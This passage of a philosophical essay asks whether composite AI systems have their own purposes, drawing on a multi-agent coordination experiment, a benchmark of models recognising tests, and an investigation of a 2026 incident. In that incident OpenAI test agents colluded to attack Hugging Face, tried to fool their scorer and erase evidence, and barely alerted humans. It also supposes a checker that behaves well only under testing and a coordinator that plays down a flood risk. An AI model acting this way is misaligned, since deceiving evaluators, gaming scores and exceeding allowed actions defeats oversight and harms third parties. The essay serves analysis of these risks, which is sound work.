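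Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents got the rules and the advice to halve the range. In the second, each agent also got a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to consider what the others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

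Riedl measured synergy to find out whether a group was more than a collection of individuals. Synergy is the information that two agents' guesses carry together but neither carries alone. For example, a group's next total might be too high whenever two particular agents guess on the same side of their fair share, and too low whenever they guess on opposite sides. An observer would need to see both guesses to predict whether the next total will be too high or too low, because either guess alone would reveal nothing about it.

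For each pair of agents, he calculated how much their present guesses reveal about their next ones and divided this into four parts:

information = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *R* + *S*

*U*₁ is what only the first agent's guess provides, *U*₂ is what only the second agent's guess provides, *R* is what either guess would provide, and *S* is the synergy. He then shuffled the guesses many times and recalculated *S* to see how large it would be by chance.

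Taken together, the groups in each condition showed synergy. Tested individually, 37% of the plain groups passed, compared with 44% of those with personas and 18% of those told to think about the others. Other measures favored the groups told to think about the others. They were the only ones to pass when Riedl used finer categories and compared the groups with imaginary agents that simply halve the range. They were also the only groups in which the guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error, and their agents settled into the most distinct roles. One agent explained that if somebody else picked 9 or 10, its own 8 would cover the lower part of the range.

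Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. However, groups whose agents were told to think about the others didn't win significantly more often. Selection among groups can't favour a way of coordinating that has no effect on success, yet a few sentences in their prompts made these agents coordinate differently. Riedl didn't train them, so the change came from the model's existing ability to follow such an instruction, not from past selection of winning groups.

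The agents' knowledge of the goal did not give their groups a new purpose either. Every prompt told them to help the group reach the number, so the goal was Riedl's. The agents carried it into the system much as a TERMES robot carries the user's plan of a castle. Understanding can also be a hindrance. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, some agents never stopped reasoning about how to reconcile their own search with the group's confusing results.

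### Recognising the test

A termite colony gains nothing by behaving well only at certain times, because every daughter colony adds to its reproductive success, whenever it is produced. Training scores a model only on certain attempts, and developers usually test it further before releasing it. A model that recognised when it was being trained or tested could behave well then and differently the rest of the time.

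*EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), measures how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

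The main result is each model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These numbers depend on details of the method. Using a fixed set of questions instead of questions chosen to suit the model could lower its result by as much as 0.08. All the judges also rated records written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than records written by others, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers only partly corrected for this.

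They also asked the models directly, but this reveals little about how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested. To study that, researchers mostly read the reasoning that models write as they work. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite work on OpenAI's o3, which began to reason about how it was being tested during training aimed only at making it more capable. The true rates may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

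Suppose, as an invented example, that the checker in the system that writes flood reports recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 20% of real jobs for tests, and checks figures carefully only when it believes that someone is testing it. (A judge with these error rates would have an AUROC of 0.85, well within the range that Li and colleagues found.) The checker would then check carefully in 90% of the designer's tests but in only 20% of its real jobs for the town council.

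Training might not correct this. If separate parameters governed the checker's behaviour in real use, they would have no effect on any scored attempt, so training would not change them. But in real models the same parameters affect behaviour in many situations, so good behaviour learned in training can carry over to real use.

Termites also behave differently in different conditions, building ridges in the sunny savannah and domes in the shaded forest. But colonies in both places leave daughter colonies, so selection can improve both responses. Only one of the checker's two responses is ever scored. The training objective would then explain why the checker is careful in tests, but its behaviour elsewhere would need another explanation.

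The evidence does not establish that today's models behave like this checker. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests, and deliberately did not examine whether recognising a test changes how they behave. Some of the studies they cite suggest that it does, because altering the internal signals associated with recognising tests changed how models behaved on questions of safety.

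### A goal that nobody assigned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest independent account of the agents' apparent goals is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote.

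OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work alone, each assigned to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. But the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

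Most of these agents appear to have wanted information about the program that would score them, and to have hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could show several interests, and METR didn't check the classifications in detail.

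The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a right answer that they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it. An imaginary test can affect what an agent does if the agent believes in it. Selection couldn't produce anything like this directly, because a predator that never existed can't have influenced how termites build mounds.

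Passing the test was at least close to what OpenAI had asked for, although the agents pursued it by forbidden means. Helping one another was further from what OpenAI had asked for. Each agent had its own task and expected its own score, yet METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing anything. Some took risks that could ruin their own task, or ended their own run early, to get information for what they called the "collective". The simulated robots with individual scores, by contrast, had neglected the large tokens that benefited the whole team.

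Some of these sacrifices were smaller than they look. An agent that had seen an answer obtained by cheating assumed that the scorer would disqualify it, so it thought it had little to lose. One wrote that its own prospects might already be near zero, which made the sacrifice rational. Other agents also pressured volunteers to keep their promises.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, but being copies doesn't have the same effect in training as kinship has among termites. A sterile termite works for winged relatives that carry many of the same genes. In the policy-gradient method, the update for an agent's action uses that agent's own score. If one copy helps another and only the other's score rises, the update doesn't make helping more likely, and if helping lowers the helper's score, the update makes it less likely.

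A shared score would reward agents for helping each other. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents treated requests from strangers as instructions. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the question is open.

The agents used their habit of helping, whatever its source, to build things that nobody had designed for them. One agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently. Its mailbox filled up, and the practice spread. One agent that adopted it wrote that a mailbox would have fewer entries to search than the main board.

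The agents also had rules for pausing shared work and vetoing plans. When one agent asked for consent to email a stranger about access to some data, another vetoed the email on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed. These rules didn't always work. Another agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

The empty mailbox was a failure and the full one a success by the standard of the agents' shared project. By OpenAI's standard, there should have been no mailboxes at all, and earlier mailboxes on the board can't have set the standard because there weren't any. The project also explains why the mailboxes existed. A source of purpose has to explain why something exists and set the standard for its success, so the project qualifies, and it was inside the system.

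Even if training produced the project, that doesn't make training the source of its purpose. By the same reasoning, human evolution would be the source of the purpose in everything Gaudí built. Going back to earlier causes is no more justified here than it was for the developer's wish for right answers.

The evidence has a serious weakness. The records were so long that METR had AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught some errors and think they probably missed others. They couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. An agent's written reasons may also differ from what actually caused its actions. The mailboxes, vetoes and messages are more reliable evidence because they show what the agents did.

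### Writing instructions for others

A termite can influence another termite by leaving soil in its path, but it can't rewrite the other's building rule. A coordinating model does something close to rewriting that rule when it writes instructions for the models below it. Riedl changed how groups coordinated by adding a few sentences to a prompt, and a coordinating model can add such sentences itself.

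One of the agents in the July incident took on this part without anyone assigning it. After receiving notes from an agent whose run was nearing its end, it decided to delegate and set up several lines of work aimed at fooling the scorer. It chose agents to lead them, complained about duplicated effort, and appointed new leaders when a project had stalled. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents that received them often passed parts on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this one agent.

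It had less control than Gaudí did. Agents broke holds, overwrote one another's work and complained about it. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the days METR studied, and METR can't tell how much the coordination helped them and how much it distracted them.

A system that can reorganise itself has taken over part of the designer's work. Usually the roles it writes still serve the designer's purpose. If she asks for a reliable flood report and the coordinator tells the checker to compare every figure with its source, the checker's role serves her purpose, although she never wrote its instructions. Gaudí's masons likewise served his purpose when they took their instructions from foremen. If the coordinator has come to pursue a different goal, the roles it writes serve that goal instead, and nobody could discover this by reading only the designer's prompts.

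When a coordinator is trained on a team score, the score only partly explains the coordinator's instructions. Moonshot's orchestrator learned how to divide up a search from thousands of earlier ones, and the score explains that skill. But on a new question the orchestrator may write an instruction that no model has written before, and to explain that instruction one also has to know how the orchestrator understood the question.

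### How much understanding it takes

A component can understand its own job without understanding the whole. The model that finds rainfall records needn't be told that the council is worried about a low bridge. Many of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had no clear idea how it would help them and just hoped to find something useful. It is still nearly true of such components that none has the outcome in mind. But the outcome can be planned if even one component has it in mind and directs the others. Even if a mason at the Sagrada Família had known nothing about the church beyond his own stones, its shape would still have come from Gaudí's plan.

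An agent can also understand a goal without adopting it. The July agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few held back for that reason. METR found one agent that refused to take part and between three and six that considered alerting a human, none of which did. The agents understood what OpenAI wanted well enough to know that they were departing from it, but OpenAI's purpose did not govern what the system did.

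An experimenter can test whether a component has adopted a goal by changing what the component is told about that goal. For example, the experimenter could tell the checker that the council cares only about the bridge, then see whether it spends its time on the bridge. Riedl's experiment can't settle this for his agents, because every group knew the goal. The July incident is closer to a test, though nobody planned it as one, because the agents' behavior depended on what they took the rules to be. Those that believed they had already disqualified themselves looked for ways to erase the evidence and sometimes volunteered for experiments that could end their run.

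Dennett would resist the question of whether such agents really understand. He ranks design processes by how much comprehension goes into them, with termites well below Gaudí and much of human culture in between. In traditional boat-building, one of his examples, builders copy the boats that come back from the sea, and the boats improve over generations. The builders may have theories, right or wrong, about why a certain hull works, but they can copy only the boats that return. Comprehension and selection can therefore both shape the same boat, and adding some of one doesn't stop the other.

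The spread of mailboxes among the July agents resembles this, except that it took hours instead of generations and at least one agent gave a good reason for copying. That would put the agents above the boat builders on this point. But the same agents also confidently predicted when their systems would reset, based on almost no evidence, and were wrong.

In his 2017 book, Dennett expected computers to become ever more competent but not to comprehend anything soon, because they lack autonomy and social practices, according to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*. The July agents had improvised some crude social practices, which weakens his reason for doubt. It would still be rash to infer that they comprehended anything, and Dennett also advised against crediting a creature with comprehension if its competence can be explained without it.

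Other philosophers deny that a computer program could understand anything. John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for matching Chinese characters with other characters. People outside the room think the answers come from a Chinese speaker, although nobody in the room understands Chinese. On this view, a language model also follows rules for matching symbols without understanding them.

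The argument about purpose doesn't depend on who is right about this. To count as a second source of purpose, a component needs something in it that stands for the outcome and guides what the component does. It should also find new ways to reach the outcome when the old ones fail, and set up new arrangements for that purpose. Without these last two conditions a thermostat would qualify, because its setting stands for a temperature and guides the heating. The July agents met both. Searle could call what they did empty manipulation of symbols, but he would still have to mention the scorer to explain it. Riedl is similarly careful to say that synergy in his groups is a fact about how the parts relate, not a sign of sophisticated thought.

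### A wall that nobody wanted

Human organisations show that a system's purpose can differ from the purposes of its parts, even when those parts understand a great deal. Such organisations are also a common yardstick for AI. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and list large collectives of AI agents as one way it might arise.

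In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a puzzle about voting. Suppose a council of three must decide whether to build a flood wall, and all three members agree that the council should build it only if a flood is likely, the wall would hold and the town can afford it.

| | Is a flood likely? | Would the wall hold? | Can the town afford it? | Build the wall? |
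|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views conflict even though each member's views are consistent. If the council votes on the three conditions and acts on the results, it will build a wall that all its members oppose. If it votes on the wall itself, it will reject a wall that meets every condition it has accepted. List and Pettit argue that a group can't always form consistent views by following the majority of its members, and that an organisation can therefore have views and aims that are not just the sum of its members'.

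The members of this council understand everything about the decision, but they have no say in how the procedure turns their three opinions into one. Whoever wrote the procedure may never have thought of this case. Three checking models that vote on separate conditions for a flood report would produce the same result, and making each model more capable wouldn't help as long as they disagreed in this pattern.

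A clerk at a large insurance company knows that the company exists to make money, and she may understand its business better than its owners do. She didn't choose that goal, and she may not care about it beyond her salary. The company's founders, its rules and the failure of its less profitable competitors explain more about how it is organised than her wishes do. So a whole can get its purpose from outside its members' minds even when they know what that purpose is.

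The comparison also has a limit, because dozens of clerks who found a way to talk privately could start a union or a fraud, and some of what they did would then serve their own purpose. The July agents were in roughly that position.

### What remains of the termite argument

A composite whose components can understand can still be organised towards an outcome, as a termite mound is, but it may be organised towards more than one. In an OpenAI evaluation designed to measure how well agents break into software, hundreds of agents organised themselves to fool the scorer.

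Biologists can treat good organisation among termites as evidence of selection because the workers couldn't have planned it. That inference fails once a component has the outcome in mind. Good organisation in a composite AI may come from training, from the designer's prompts or from a component that worked out what to do during the task. Telling these sources apart takes separate evidence, which one can get by changing the score while keeping the prompts the same, or the reverse. Riedl varied the prompts and gave all his GPT-4.1 agents the same parameters, so the differences in coordination between the conditions must have come from the prompts.

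The claim about history holds only in part. Termite workers have their building rules because those rules helped earlier colonies, and a component trained on a team score has many of its dispositions because they raised that score earlier in training. This explanation covers how a retriever chooses passages and how an orchestrator has learned to divide up work, but not how a component behaves in situations it can tell apart from training, or the arrangements it invents on the spot.

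The philosophical premise that a thing is for the effect that explains its existence does not depend on whether anyone understands. But a mailbox with no predecessors has no earlier effects to explain it. Ruth Millikan answers this kind of problem with the example of a chameleon, which may take on a pattern of colours that no chameleon has ever displayed. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it exists to make chameleons match their surroundings. Similarly, a new instruction from an orchestrator could inherit its function from the skill that produced it, which exists because it raised the team's score.

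This explanation works for much of what components invent. It even works for much of the July incident, if training had rewarded agents for getting past a scorer. It works less well for an agent that gives up its own chance of a passing score to help strangers, unless OpenAI had trained it on a shared score. And it can't account for the standard the agents themselves used to judge a plan, which depended on a check that didn't exist. To explain that standard, we have to mention a goal and a belief that the agents had, so we need a second source of purpose inside the system.

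Most composites in use probably don't need a further source of purpose. If the flood system's checker compares figures with their sources because the designer asked for it and training made it able to, her wish and the training score fully explain the checking. But suppose the coordinator reads the council's old letters, decides that the members would prefer not to be alarmed, and tells the drafting model to play down the risk to the bridge. The resulting paragraph is meant to keep the members calm, and that purpose comes from the coordinator's decision rather than the council's request.
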